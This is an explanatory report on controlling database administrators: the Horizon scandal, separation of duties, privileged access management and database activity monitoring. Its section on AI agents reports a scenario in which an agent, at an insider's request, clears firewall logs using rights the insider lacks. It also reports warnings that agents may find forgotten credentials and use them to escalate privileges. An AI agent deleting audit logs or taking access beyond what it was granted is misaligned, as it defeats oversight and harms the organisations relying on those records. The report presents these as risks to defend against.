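Ernst & Young, the Post Office's auditor, warned in its letter for the year to March 2011 that it had "again identified weaknesses", mainly in how outside IT suppliers controlled their systems. It also found that another supplier's developers could put their own uncontrolled changes into the live Credence system, and that several Credence users, some on shared accounts, could alter reports that the business might use as audit evidence.

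Fujitsu began logging privileged users' actions only four years after that letter. The version history in *Post Office Account User Access Guide* (Steptoe, 2023) shows that Fujitsu added rules on managing APPSUP access to the guide only in October 2017, during the litigation. By August 2023 the guide treated APPSUP access as temporary. Both the requesting manager and a member of the account's leadership team had to approve new privileged access, and security staff checked every month whether each holder still needed it and whether anyone held conflicting duties. In an emergency outside office hours, staff could still get access with a duty manager's approval and complete the paperwork later.

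These rules for deciding who gets access are sensible, but they came too late to help the courts. They also cannot recreate logs for the years when people were being prosecuted.

### What an incomplete log can and cannot prove

Fraser found that remote changes had affected some accounts, as in the 2007 case, but this does not show that anyone at Fujitsu altered any given subpostmaster's accounts. The trial was about what Horizon's staff and software could do, and he left individual losses for later trials. Those trials never took place, because the parties had settled days before he delivered the judgment. For most claimants, nobody can now tell whether remote changes affected their accounts.

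A log that shows no tampering is evidence that none occurred only if tampering would have shown up in it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that support staff altered a branch's figures on a given day. If the log would have recorded 99% of such changes and shows none, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the log cannot record such changes, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

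Horizon's log-on records from 2009 to 2015 could rule out changes by privileged users on any day when none of them had logged on. But the central database held every branch's transactions, and someone used the privileged APPSUP role on roughly every working day. If those uses were spread evenly, the records could rule out such changes on few working days for any branch.

Even a 1 in 1,000 chance matters here, because the subpostmasters in court were not a random sample. Their accounts already showed an unexplained shortfall, and theft by a subpostmaster is rare too. If one branch in 1,000 has a thief in charge and another one in 1,000 has a shortfall that the system created, both explanations are unlikely for a typical branch, but they are equally likely once a shortfall has appeared. A court needs to compare the two rates, and the Post Office had no reliable figure for how often the system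 created shortfalls. The same problem applies to an argument its barrister made about bugs, suggesting to Coyne that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through one.

In practice, subpostmasters often had to prove that Horizon was wrong, even in criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Parliament had repealed a rule that made prosecutors show that a computer had been working properly, and from 2000 English courts presumed that it had been unless there was evidence otherwise. In civil cases the Post Office argued that subpostmasters who completed a branch statement had agreed to the figures in it, even though they could not continue trading without completing one. In 2007 the High Court held that Lee Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong, and he lost. Chambers, who gave evidence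 for the Post Office, had written in an internal email less than a year before the judgment that one Horizon bug "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

Castleton could not have met that burden from his own records. Subpostmasters could print only the previous 42 days of transaction logs, later 60, and these did not show what Fujitsu's staff had done. A fairer rule would put the burden on whoever runs the system and chooses what to log. If they cannot produce a record that would have shown interference, they should not be able to argue that a lack of evidence means there was none. Fraser reasoned similarly when he blamed Fujitsu's "plainly inadequate records" for the experts' inability to say how often its staff had used their powers.

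A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has since published thousands of documents, including the solicitors' table, the 2017 draft and Fujitsu's access guide. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. The inquiry left Horizon's technical history for later.

In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met set criteria, without examining each case. Ministers accepted that this would also clear some people who had stolen.

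## Does dividing duties between people work?

The Post Office argued that no lone insider could disguise a change. This relied on separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task, or the task and its oversight, between people so that no one person can complete and conceal it. Fujitsu had not fully separated the duties. Proper separation makes abuse harder because a dishonest administrator has to recruit or fool somebody. How much harder depends on details that an organisation chart doesn't show, such as who picks the approver and who can change the roles.

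### Two keys

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, and they credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. An organisation can give the two keys to different people, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes, so that one mistake or one dishonest keyholder is not enough to open the lock.

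Much early research on computer security served the military, which worried mainly about secrets getting out. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of Ernst & Whinney, an accounting firm, presented a paper arguing that this work had neglected businesses' need for correct data. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, summarises their proposal as a policy based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

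A well-formed transaction is a change that staff can make only through a program that keeps the data consistent. For example, a bookkeeping program cannot take £100 from one account without adding it to another. But consistent books can still be false, so Clark and Wilson also wanted separation of duties. If one employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the supplier, no single employee can arrange payment for goods that don't exist.

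A DBA gets round both protections by working directly in the database, which requires neither the payroll program nor a manager's approval. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) designed a way for computers to enforce the division of duties. It closely resembles paper controls, in which a voucher collects signatures as it passes from desk to desk. But a DBA may also be able to edit the table that holds the signatures. Dividing duties among an application's users therefore does little to control the people who run its database, so the organisation has to divide the administrators' work as well.

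### Splitting the task, approving it or keeping the log

An organisation can divide a database administrator's (DBA's) duties in three ways. It can split the task, so that one administrator creates accounts but cannot read salaries, while another maintains the salary tables but cannot create accounts. It can require approval, so that when a DBA writes a command to correct 3,000 payslips, a second DBA reads it before it runs. (The NSA announced a two-person rule for its administrators after Edward Snowden's leaks, and some AI developers have one for access to model weights.) Or it can let the DBA work alone but have security staff keep the log of every command on a machine where the DBA has no account.

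Splitting a task and requiring approval can prevent abuse, whereas giving someone else custody of the log can only reveal it. Custody is less disruptive, though, because urgent work at night doesn't have to wait for a colleague. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical about relying on records of a break-in, since a clever attacker can undo records kept inside the computer. Moving the log to a machine that someone else controls answers much of that objection, provided that the custodian reads it. HCL's security guide for its Informix database warns that never reviewing audit data is equivalent to turning auditing off. It is actually worse than that, because auditing may slow the database down.

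Giving someone else custody of the audit trail also means that one more person can see the data. Under HCL's guide, Informix's audit analyst has permission to view everything in the database, because the analyst must interpret events that involve sensitive information.

### What the rules require

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires managers of US-listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. The Act does not mention DBAs, but a person who can edit the ledger directly can falsify the accounts, so auditors ask who has that access, who approved it and who reviews its use.

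PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, is far more specific. Version 4.0.1 requires a log of every action by anyone with administrative access, including anything that person does by hand through an application or system account. Organisations must also log access to the logs, protect the logs from modification, and promptly copy them to a central server or another medium that is hard to alter. They must review the most important logs at least daily.

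US agencies follow NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). It catalogues controls and recommends a baseline for each level of harm a system failure could do: low, moderate or high. Control AC-5 requires an agency to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights to match. The accompanying discussion, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, adds that staff who administer access should not also administer auditing. AC-6(9) requires a log of privileged functions, and AU-9 requires agencies to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion.

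AU-9(4), an extension of that last control, allows only some privileged users to manage logging. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* explains that administrators who are under audit may block logging or alter the records.

The catalogue also contains controls that require two people to authorise an action, such as changing a system, destroying a backup or deleting audit records. Even the high baseline includes none of these, so an agency could meet it while letting an administrator delete its backups alone. The rules push organisations much harder towards log custody than towards two-person approval.

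### How database products divide the work

Oracle Database Vault is an add-on that lets a company put sensitive tables in a "realm", a protected zone where a DBA's general privileges do not work. Oracle divides the work into three responsibilities. An account manager creates users, a security owner sets the rules for realms, and DBAs back up, tune and patch the database without access to business data. Engineers at Oracle A-Team stress that the Vault is meant to stop only operations that could weaken security, such as creating rogue users or disabling auditing, and not normal administration.

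Some tasks need two of these people. If someone who helps configure the Vault forgets their password, the account manager cannot reset it while that person holds the configuration role. According to Oracle, the security owner must first remove the role, then the account manager changes the password, and then the security owner restores the role.

Informix, which IBM also sells, focuses on dividing control of the audit trail. A server administrator runs the database, a security officer chooses which actions to audit, and an audit analyst configures auditing and reads the results.

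| | Oracle Database Vault | Informix |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the database | DBAs, without access to protected tables | Server administrator |
| Who sets the security rules | Security owner | Security officer, who chooses what to audit |
| Who reads the audit record | Security owner or a security analyst | Audit analyst |
| Who can get round the division | Security owner; anyone with full control of the operating system | Operating-system administrator; anyone with the built-in "informix" account |

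Neither Informix nor Oracle Database Vault forces a customer to assign the roles to different people. Auditing is off on a new Informix installation, and on Unix a single group holds all three roles by default. IBM's *Data Access* says that Informix can implement separation of duties but "does not enforce this policy". Oracle says that in one of its cloud databases, one administrator starts with both of the Vault's main security roles.

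Oracle also tells customers that auditors check for separate accounts for different responsibilities, and that the number of people using them matters less. Separate accounts help if an outsider steals one password, but they don't stop an employee who knows both passwords.

### The odds of finding a willing approver

Suppose a company divides duties between different people, and a DBA who wants to raise a friend's salary needs one colleague's approval. If 1% of staff would approve anything and the system picks the approver at random, the check fails 1 time in 100.

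If the DBA can ask any of 49 colleagues, the check fails whenever at least one of them is willing. Each colleague refuses with probability 0.99, so all 49 refuse with probability 0.99^49, or about 61%, which leaves the DBA about a 39% chance of finding a willing colleague. The staff are just as honest as before, but the control is 39 times as likely to fail because the DBA chooses the approver.

Clark and Wilson recommended selecting people at random, so that conspirators could succeed only by luck. The software has to prevent a DBA from withdrawing a request and resubmitting it until it reaches a friendly approver, which it can do by sending any resubmitted request back to the original approver.

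The calculation assumes that each colleague's willingness is independent of the others', which is rarely true in a real office. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the whole team is corrupt and a 99% chance that everyone the DBA might ask is honest. Asking all 49 colleagues then finds an accomplice only 1% of the time, no better than asking one. Extra approvers don't help either, because requiring two random approvers leaves the failure rate at 1 in 100, whereas it would fall to about 1 in 10,000 if colleagues were independent.

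The 39% figure also leaves out the risk that a colleague will report the DBA. Suppose that one in ten honest colleagues would do so, and that the DBA asks people one at a time until someone agrees or reports the request. The DBA then succeeds only about 9% of the time, and a colleague reports the attempt about nine times in ten. If half of honest colleagues would report it, the DBA succeeds only about 2% of the time. A culture in which people report such requests may therefore do as much good as the approval software.

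Real insiders can improve their odds, because they know whom to ask. Muneeb Akhter, for example, asked his twin brother.

### Approval without scrutiny

A dishonest DBA may not need a corrupt colleague if approvers are too busy to read every request. If they approve 30% of requests without reading them, a dishonest request sent to a random approver will succeed at least 30% of the time. Submitting one is also much safer than asking a colleague to collude, because it looks like any other request. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that someone has a chance to judge whether they need it. An approver who clicks without reading follows the rule without making that judgment.

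Even people who look at a request can miss what is wrong with it, and adding reviewers helps little if they all share the same wrong belief. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and instead sent them almost $900 million. The bank required three people to review the payment. A federal judge found in 2021 that all three passed it because they misunderstood the payment software in the same way.

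The approver may also know too little about the work to check it. The Post Office, for example, approved the 2007 correction that came just before a branch's $1,000 loss.

Defenders of approval argue that it deters misuse even when approvers are careless, because a DBA can't know which requests a colleague will read, and each request leaves a record that a second person has seen. This argument is good when requests are few and short, as they might be for changes to salary data, but much weaker when an approver gets forty long scripts a day. An auditor who samples the records can check that changes were approved, but usually can't tell whether the approver understood them. A company could test this by occasionally submitting harmless requests that should be rejected and counting how many the approvers reject.

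### Small teams

A company with two DBAs cannot assign approvers at random. Each DBA approves the other's work, and when one is on holiday the other has to wait or go ahead alone. Vendors make allowances for small teams. Oracle (2024) tells organisations with few DBAs that they can give several Vault responsibilities to the same administrator. HCL accepts that a site may not have enough people to separate the server administrator from the security officer, but says it is essential that someone else be in charge of auditing.

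HCL's priority seems right. A company with one DBA has nobody qualified to check the DBA's commands beforehand, but a finance manager or an outside firm can still hold the log. They might not understand every command, but if they get the log in a form they can read, they could notice that a salary changed on a day when nobody had approved a raise.

### The administrator who can reassign the roles

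Saltzer and Schroeder described how to test whether a division of duties is real. To find out whether an employee called O'Hara could get access to a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who can make that change, and so on.

After the CIA revoked his rights, Schulte would have passed the first check but failed a later one, because he still controlled the underlying server.

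Database Vault and Informix also fail the test in some respects, according to their manuals. Oracle's security owner cannot create user accounts, but can add themselves to a realm and so get access to its data. In databases that still use Oracle's older form of auditing, the same role can delete the Vault's audit records. In more recent releases, according to Oracle, people need a separate authorisation to manage auditing while the Vault is on. IBM's *Database System Security Officer* warns that Informix's security officer could turn off auditing for a particular user. The operating-system administrator decides whether Informix separates the roles at all, and adds the accounts that hold them.

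Companies can't abolish these powers, because somebody has to be able to repair the roles when staff leave or forget their passwords. Oracle warns that if a company loses every account with the Vault's security owner role, it can recover the role only by restoring the database to a time when someone knew the password. Oracle therefore recommends keeping a backup account, which gives the company another powerful account to protect.

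Defenders have two good replies. Role changes are much rarer than ordinary commands, so a company can have two people examine each one carefully, even if it cannot do that for daily maintenance. And if the database sends its log to another team's machine as events happen, a security owner who adds themselves to the payroll realm leaves an entry that they cannot remove. For the same reason, IBM and HCL insist on auditing everything the security officer does with the auditing tool.

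Both replies are weaker against someone with full control of the operating system. That person can read unencrypted database files, stop any program and log in as any user, including the one that owns the Oracle software. Oracle states that the Vault does not protect against this. Encrypting the data helps against someone who browses the files. Oracle also recommends keeping the passwords for these accounts in a separate system that releases them only for a particular job, and recording what the administrator does, including keystrokes and video if necessary.

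## What does privileged access management do, and where does it stop?

Oracle advises keeping administrators' passwords in a separate system and recording their work. Privileged access management (PAM) tools do both, and they grant access only for a limited time. They can't stop a DBA from misusing an approved session, but they make it harder to open one without a named person, a stated reason, an end time and a record that the DBA doesn't control.

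### One request, step by step

Suppose a DBA has to correct the 3,000 payslips with doubled overtime. The DBA logs in to the PAM system with a personal user name, a password and a one-time code from a phone. The DBA then selects the payroll database, gives a reason and enters the number of the support ticket that reported the bug. The system checks whether its rules allow this DBA to access the database, and a colleague may have to approve the request.

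The PAM system keeps the database's administrator password in a vault, an encrypted store of credentials. A gateway, a server between the DBA's computer and the database, fetches the password and logs in with it, so the DBA never sees it. The DBA works through that connection while the gateway records the session as text, video or both. After two hours the gateway cuts the connection, and the PAM system replaces the password with a new random one.

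| Step | What it improves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Attribution | Links a session on a shared account to one person |
| Reason and ticket | None of the three directly | Gives a reviewer something to compare with the DBA's actions |
| Approval | None of the three directly | May stop a bad request before it starts |
| Hidden password | Completeness and attribution | The DBA can't use the account outside the gateway |
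| Recorded session | Completeness and integrity | Keeps a record on a machine the DBA doesn't run |
| Expiry and new password | Completeness and attribution | A copied password stops working |

NIST's *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* describes a laboratory system with most of these steps, including a password change after each session, but recording was optional. The guide, by Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018), is still a draft because NIST stopped developing it in July 2022.

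NIST also built a version without a shared password. It temporarily raised the rights of the administrator's own account, and the administrator then connected directly to the target system. This improves attribution because the target's log shows a personal account. But the session doesn't pass through a gateway, so the target has to log everything itself, and an administrator may be able to alter that log. NIST partly compensated for this with monitoring software on the administrator's workstation.

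### Two hours a week instead of all year

A DBA with standing privilege has administrator rights for all 8,760 hours of the year. Limiting those rights to two hours a week cuts the total to 104 hours, a reduction of almost 99%. Someone who stole the DBA's login and tried it at a random moment would have administrator rights about 1.2% of the time.

The reduction in hours of administrator access shrinks quickly if access is generous. Eight hours every working day comes to 2,080 hours a year, only 76% less than year-round access. If ten DBAs each take two hours a week at different times, somebody has administrator rights for 1,040 hours, or 12% of the year. An attacker who controls a DBA's computer can also wait for the next session.

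Exposed hours are a poor guide to the risk from a dishonest DBA, who chooses when to request access and may not need it for long. Muneeb Akhter needed less than an hour. Time limits could still have helped at Opexus, because the company overlooked his connection when it fired him. If his rights had been off by default and no session was already open, he would have had to request access after being fired.

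The *Security Standard* (2026) from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, requires the department's staff and suppliers to replace permanent administrator access with time-limited access "where technically feasible". They must also suspend any privileged account unused for four weeks and review the rest every 90 days.

### Break-glass access

If a PAM system holds every administrator's password and fails, nobody can log in to repair it. Organisations therefore keep "break-glass" access, which is emergency access that skips normal approval. DWP exempts break-glass accounts from automatic password changes, presumably so that a sealed copy of the password still works when the automation fails.

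Emergency access can depend on too many people. In its access guide for the Post Office, Fujitsu warned that staff might not get emergency access outside business hours if the people who set it up were unavailable. But a dishonest engineer could also use emergency access that was available instantly.

Once someone has used break-glass access, approval can no longer prevent anything, and the session may also have bypassed the recorder, so the remaining control is a review afterwards. The reviewer needs an alarm that the person couldn't switch off, to learn that the account was used, and a log that the person couldn't alter, to compare what they did with the stated emergency. The reviewer also has to check that the password has been changed.

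Suppose a DBA invents an emergency to raise a friend's salary. The DBA will have to explain the emergency if a reviewer examines every use of the account, but has a 90% chance of never being asked if the reviewer examines only one use in ten. Even a perfect review can't take back data the DBA has already copied.

Reviews are easier to do well when staff keep the emergency route for real emergencies, as Fujitsu's did not with the APPSUP role.

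### What the gateway misses

A gateway records only the sessions that pass through it. It misses administrators who connect to the database directly from elsewhere on the network, and anyone who works on the server's own console or on a backup. A company can configure the database to refuse other connections, but some administrator has to maintain that rule. Official rules can also leave gaps. DWP requires administrators of its less critical systems to connect remotely through secure intermediate servers, unless they use a web console from one of the department's trusted devices.

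The vault protects only the passwords in it. A server may have local accounts whose passwords were never added, such as one that its installer created years ago or one that a project team needed for a week and forgot. NIST's design included software that searches for privileged accounts, but it can search only the systems it can reach. DWP tells staff to avoid local privileged accounts and to seek a formal exception for any they can't avoid.

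Programs also need credentials to log in to the database. A payroll program may have to log in at 3 am, when nobody is there to enter a code from a phone, so it uses a stored password or key. Anyone who changes that password must simultaneously update every program that uses it, and a mistake could keep employees from being paid on time. It is easier to leave the password alone for years, and many engineers may see it in that time. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about the credentials of AI agents, says that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

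DWP's standard requires every shared or service account to have an accountable owner, a defined purpose and an expiry date. When someone who could use an account's password leaves, staff must change the password as soon as possible. Where systems support it, programs must prove their identity through the platform they run on instead of using a fixed password. This removes the password that an engineer could copy, but an administrator who controls the platform may still be able to run a program that passes as the payroll program.

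Somebody also has to watch the recordings. Ten DBAs with two hours of access each per week produce 1,040 hours of recordings a year, more than half of one reviewer's working time. Searching the recordings' text for risky commands is faster, but if a DBA runs a prepared script, the recording may show only the script's name and not the 3,000 changes it makes. Capturing commands at the database can show what the script ran.

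According to Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management*, auditors concluded that the IRS, the US tax agency, was not reviewing one system's audit logs weekly for suspicious activity. Reviewing these ordinary logs is a much smaller task than reviewing session recordings. Some weekly summaries were missing, and one showed seven log-on attempts by a user when the underlying log showed eight.

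Finally, the person who administers the PAM system may be able to release passwords, loosen the rules, add accounts and delete recordings. Saltzer and Schroeder's questions about O'Hara apply here too, because a DBA who can't open the vault but can change who opens it can still get the password indirectly. The PAM administrators should have no duties on the payroll database, and the PAM system should send its logs to a machine they don't run. In another of NIST's laboratory systems, the administrators of the central security log also had to go through PAM. Even with these measures, an outsider who breaks into the vault may get every password at once.

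### What audits have found

The best evidence on coverage comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. TIGTA (2023) reported in March that the agency had finished deploying its PAM system and that the system was operational. IRS policy requires every application and platform to use it.

Three years later, TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) examined a cloud platform that holds more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. The PAM system managed none of the platform's 14 approved privileged accounts. The platform ran in the Treasury Department's cloud, which had its own user directory, and the PAM system couldn't manage accounts outside the IRS's network. The platform's managers had recorded the problem in January 2024, but the IRS had done nothing to fix it.

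The platform team said a Treasury security centre was monitoring the accounts, but the IRS could not give the auditors any evidence of this. TIGTA also found that someone had logged in with a privileged account that had no approved access, after a mistake in the manual approval process. In October 2025 the IRS set up a dashboard so that its insider-threat staff could watch the accounts.

TIGTA did not report that anyone had misused the 14 accounts. But without evidence of monitoring, that says little about whether anyone did.

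One audit of one platform can't show how common such gaps are. Asking companies whether they have PAM would be a poor way to find out, because the IRS could truthfully have answered yes. So could Fujitsu's Post Office team, which in November 2023 still managed privileged accounts with an Access database, Excel spreadsheets, email and SharePoint. A better survey would measure what share of privileged accounts the PAM system manages and what share of administrators' sessions it records.

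There is no good evidence on whether PAM reduces abuse. NIST's laboratory tests checked whether the products' functions worked, and TIGTA checked whether the IRS used its system. NIST's draft cited estimates that privilege misuse contributes to as many as 80% of data breaches, far above the 6% in Verizon's 2025 report. The higher figure presumably includes outsiders who stole administrators' passwords, because the same draft calls abuse by disgruntled employees relatively infrequent. PAM probably protects better against stolen passwords than against dishonest DBAs, who can log in as themselves and give a plausible reason.

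To test whether PAM reduces abuse, a company could introduce it to some teams before others and compare their rates of unapproved changes, using a record that none of the administrators control. This would be fairer than counting incidents before and after installation, because better records could raise the number of cases the company detects even as abuse falls.

### AI agents with administrator credentials

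An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do and then does it. An agent that maintains a database needs credentials, as the payroll program does, but its commands are much harder to predict. According to NIST, people commonly share their own passwords with agents. The agent's actions then appear in the log under the name of a person who may not have known what it was doing.

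The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, applies much of PAM to AI agents. It recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and receive credentials for privileged actions only when it needs them. Agents should not be able to write to logs, and a person should approve any request to delete logs. In one example, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because it has rights that the insider lacks.

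The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out giving an agent a DBA's rights over payroll. DWP is more permissive and allows agents it has approved, provided that staff fully log and monitor each agent's use and can trace it to a named user and a unique agent ID.

A time limit restrains an agent less than it restrains a person, because an agent with full rights can do much more in two hours. It would be safer to limit what the agent can change, for example to the overtime field on the 3,000 payslips named in the ticket.

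NIST warns that people who are frequently asked to approve an agent's steps learn to click "allow" without thinking, and suggests that they could approve a plan for the whole task instead. It also warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more rights. An old service password in a configuration file is therefore more dangerous when an agent can search the files, even if no human administrator would have looked there.

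As of November 2026, NIST had not published a finished guide to putting all this into practice. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set minimum rights for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to tie its actions to the person who authorised them. In November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the replies and was still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

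## Can monitoring the database itself close the gap?

Session recordings can miss what a prepared script does, but the database has to execute every command in it. That makes the database the best place to log what administrators do. It can keep the log through its built-in auditing, and an organisation can also buy a database activity monitoring (DAM) tool, which captures commands independently of the database's own logs and raises alerts on them. Both can now record nearly everything the database engine processes. But the people who administer the engine and the tool may be able to interfere with the logging, and a few malicious commands are hard to find among millions of ordinary ones.

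### How Oracle's database came to log its administrators

According to Oracle's 2001 manual, the database's built-in audit log did not record sessions by SYS, the account that owns the database's internal tables, or by anyone else who connected with administrator privileges. These connections bypassed some of the engine's internal features so that administrators could start, stop and recover the database. The operating system's log showed who had connected as an administrator, when and from which terminal, but not what they did next. Fujitsu's logs of privileged Horizon users had the same limitation from 2009 to 2015.

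After reading the manual, Amador (2001), in *Auditing actions done by the DBA*, asked an online group whether a DBA could change tables without leaving a trace, and whether anyone sold a remedy. In 2003 a DBA asked the group for help because auditors had complained that DBAs could edit audit trails and make unauthorised changes to data. Peasland (2003), in *Re: audit response*, replied that every system has some account with complete control over it, so managers have to trust whoever holds the password.

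By then, Oracle (2002) had documented a partial remedy, a setting that recorded the commands of SYS and other administrators and sent the records to the operating system's log instead of a table in the database. The setting was off by default. *HOWTO Secure and Audit Oracle 10g and 11g*, a guide to two later releases, still reminded readers that neither mandatory nor standard auditing logged what SYS did unless the customer turned this setting on.

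Oracle Database 12c introduced "unified auditing", which gathers records from many parts of the database into one table. According to Oracle's *Introduction to Auditing*, the table accepts only new entries, and nobody can log in to the account that owns it. Direct attempts to edit or delete its contents fail and leave a record. The log can cover people who log in on the server itself and commands that run inside stored procedures. Oracle's *Considerations for Transitioning from Traditional to Unified Auditing* shows that unified auditing always records changes to the audit rules, unlike the older system.

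Databases can record much more than they do by default. Oracle's *Provisioning Audit Policies* lists what the database always records, which includes administrators' commands only until the database opens for normal use. New databases also start with rules that record actions such as creating users, granting privileges and changing system settings, but not an ordinary update to a salary. Upgraded databases may lack these rules. Another policy, which US military rules require, records every command that privileged users issue directly, but customers have to switch it on.

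Fear of slowing the database is a poor reason to leave that policy off. Oracle says that auditing privileged users typically has too little effect on performance to measure, and that its tests found a mid-single-digit increase in processor load at up to 360,000 records an hour. These are Oracle's figures for its own product, but even 5 million administrator commands a month come to only about 7,000 an hour, so the true overhead could be several times higher and still be small.

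### Who can change what the engine audits

SYS holds the role that manages auditing, which lets it change the audit rules and purge old records. A DBA with access to SYS can therefore decide what the database will record about them. Changing the rules leaves an entry that a reviewer could notice, but only if the entry survives and the reviewer knows which changes to expect.

Finnigan, an independent specialist in Oracle security, confirmed in *The Security of AUDSYS and AUDSYS.AUD$UNIFIED* that an administrator can no longer delete one chosen entry, which the older trail allowed. Administrators can still purge entries in bulk, for example everything before a given date. Oracle advises customers to purge periodically, so a purge is not suspicious in itself, and somebody has to check it against the approved schedule.

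In July 2025 Finnigan also described how the log can fail by accident. Several releases run the old and new kinds of auditing side by side by default. When he turned off the old kind in a test database, the new kind stopped recording too, without a warning. An administrator removing obsolete settings could do the same, and the audit rules would still appear to be in place.

The obvious defence is to copy the records elsewhere. Since release 18c, the database can send parts of each record to the operating system's log, and Finnigan notes that an investigator can check the main trail against these copies. Oracle's *UNIFIED_AUDIT_SYSTEMLOG* explains that only key fields are sent because log entries can typically hold no more than 1,024 bytes. The copy can therefore show that a record is missing, but not necessarily everything it contained. It also needs to be moved off the server promptly, or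 a server administrator may be able to alter it.

### Where DAM came from

DAM tools grew out of network intrusion detection, which watches traffic for signs of an attack. *Understanding and Selecting a Database Activity Monitoring Solution*, a 2007 blog post by the security research firm Securosis, put the 2006 market at about $40 million. According to a reader's comment on the post, early tools captured the network traffic going to databases because built-in auditing slowed databases badly and DBAs disliked anything that interfered with them. The commenter also says vendors chose the name "database activity monitoring" partly to distinguish their products from "database monitoring", which looked at functions inside the database.

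In his report of the same title, which grew out of the blog series, Mogull says a DAM tool must capture all database commands, including administrators' commands and those that only read data, and store them securely outside the database. It must also work with several vendors' databases, keep DBAs from tampering with the record, and raise alerts when someone breaks a rule. Five DAM vendors sponsored the report, although Mogull says he developed its content independently.

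He found that most buyers wanted DAM for compliance, especially with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that companies' own security projects were a distant third reason. But another commenter on the blog post knew of a Fortune 500 company that had started a project after Sullivan's thefts from Certegy.

Analysts have since renamed the category as vendors added functions such as blocking commands and searching for sensitive data. Lane (2012) preferred "database security platform" in *Understanding and Selecting a Database Security Platform*, while the research firm Gartner adopted "database audit and protection". The core task is still to capture commands.

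### Three ways to capture commands

The least intrusive method is a network sensor that copies traffic bound for the database and extracts the commands. It puts no load on the database, and Brodsky (2016), in *Database Activity Monitoring (DAM)*, calls it a common starting point. But it misses a DBA who logs in on the server itself, because those commands never cross the network. When a stored procedure runs, the sensor also captures only the request to run it. One commenter on the Securosis post pointed out that such a request might change thousands of rows and return only a success message.

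An agent is a program on the database server that monitors commands through the operating system's kernel or by reading the database's memory. It can detect local sessions and activity inside the database. Mogull reported that leading agents slowed a server by no more than 3–5%, apparently the most that DBAs would accept. However, every server needs its own agent, and the server's administrators can usually stop it.

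A DAM tool can also collect the database's own audit records and move them to a machine DBAs don't control. This gives good coverage if the audit rules are broad enough, but the tool can't collect records the database never made. In the version Mogull described, the collector needs an administrative account on the database, so the company has one more powerful credential to protect.

| | Network sensor | Agent on the server | Database's own audit log |
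|---|---|---|---|
| Remote commands | Yes, if they pass the sensor | Yes | Yes, if the audit rules cover them |
| Local commands | No | Yes, though some early agents missed some | Yes, if the audit rules cover them |
| Encrypted connections | Only if something decrypts the traffic before the sensor | Usually, depending on where the agent reads commands | Yes |
| Commands inside stored procedures | Only the request to run the procedure | Yes, if the agent can read internal activity | Yes, unless the rules cover only commands that people issue directly |
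| Cost | No load on the database; sensors on each network route | About 3–5% of performance; software on every server | Depends on the product and volume; little for administrators alone, according to Oracle |
| Who can switch it off | Network engineers; DAM administrators | Server administrators; DAM administrators | Anyone who can change the audit rules |

The methods have different weaknesses, so Mogull recommended combining them. A DBA who can change the audit rules may have no control over a network sensor, and the network engineer who can move the sensor may not have a database account. *Audit Vault and Database Firewall*, Oracle's page about its own DAM product, describes combining audit records with inspection of network traffic. Combining methods does little, though, against someone who can administer all the collectors.

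DAM tools often record much less than Mogull's definition requires. Grushka-Cohen, Biller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Diversifying Database Activity Monitoring with Bandits* that large databases may handle hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, too many for a tool to process and log. Security staff instead write rules that select which users and activities to record. They usually write these rules when they install the tool and seldom change them. Several of the researchers worked for the IBM division that makes Guardium, a leading DAM product, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

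Such rules are likely to include DBAs, who are an obvious risk and few enough to record in full. They are more likely to miss an analyst who moves to a job with access to payroll, or an old account that staff thought was harmless. If the tool has never recorded someone, it has no baseline for detecting a change in their behaviour. The researchers proposed using part of the recording capacity for randomly chosen users. In their simulation, this covered more of the population without reducing the quality of alerts.

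### Who was using the account?

A DAM tool that monitors only the database can't distinguish between clerks who share the payroll program's service account. According to Mogull, some tools can link a command to an application's user, typically by integrating with the application or monitoring it. For example, a tool might record a clerk submitting a raise at 10.02 and match it to a salary update by the service account a moment later. With hundreds of clerks, matching by time alone could link an update to the wrong clerk. An identifier that the application attaches to each command is more precise.

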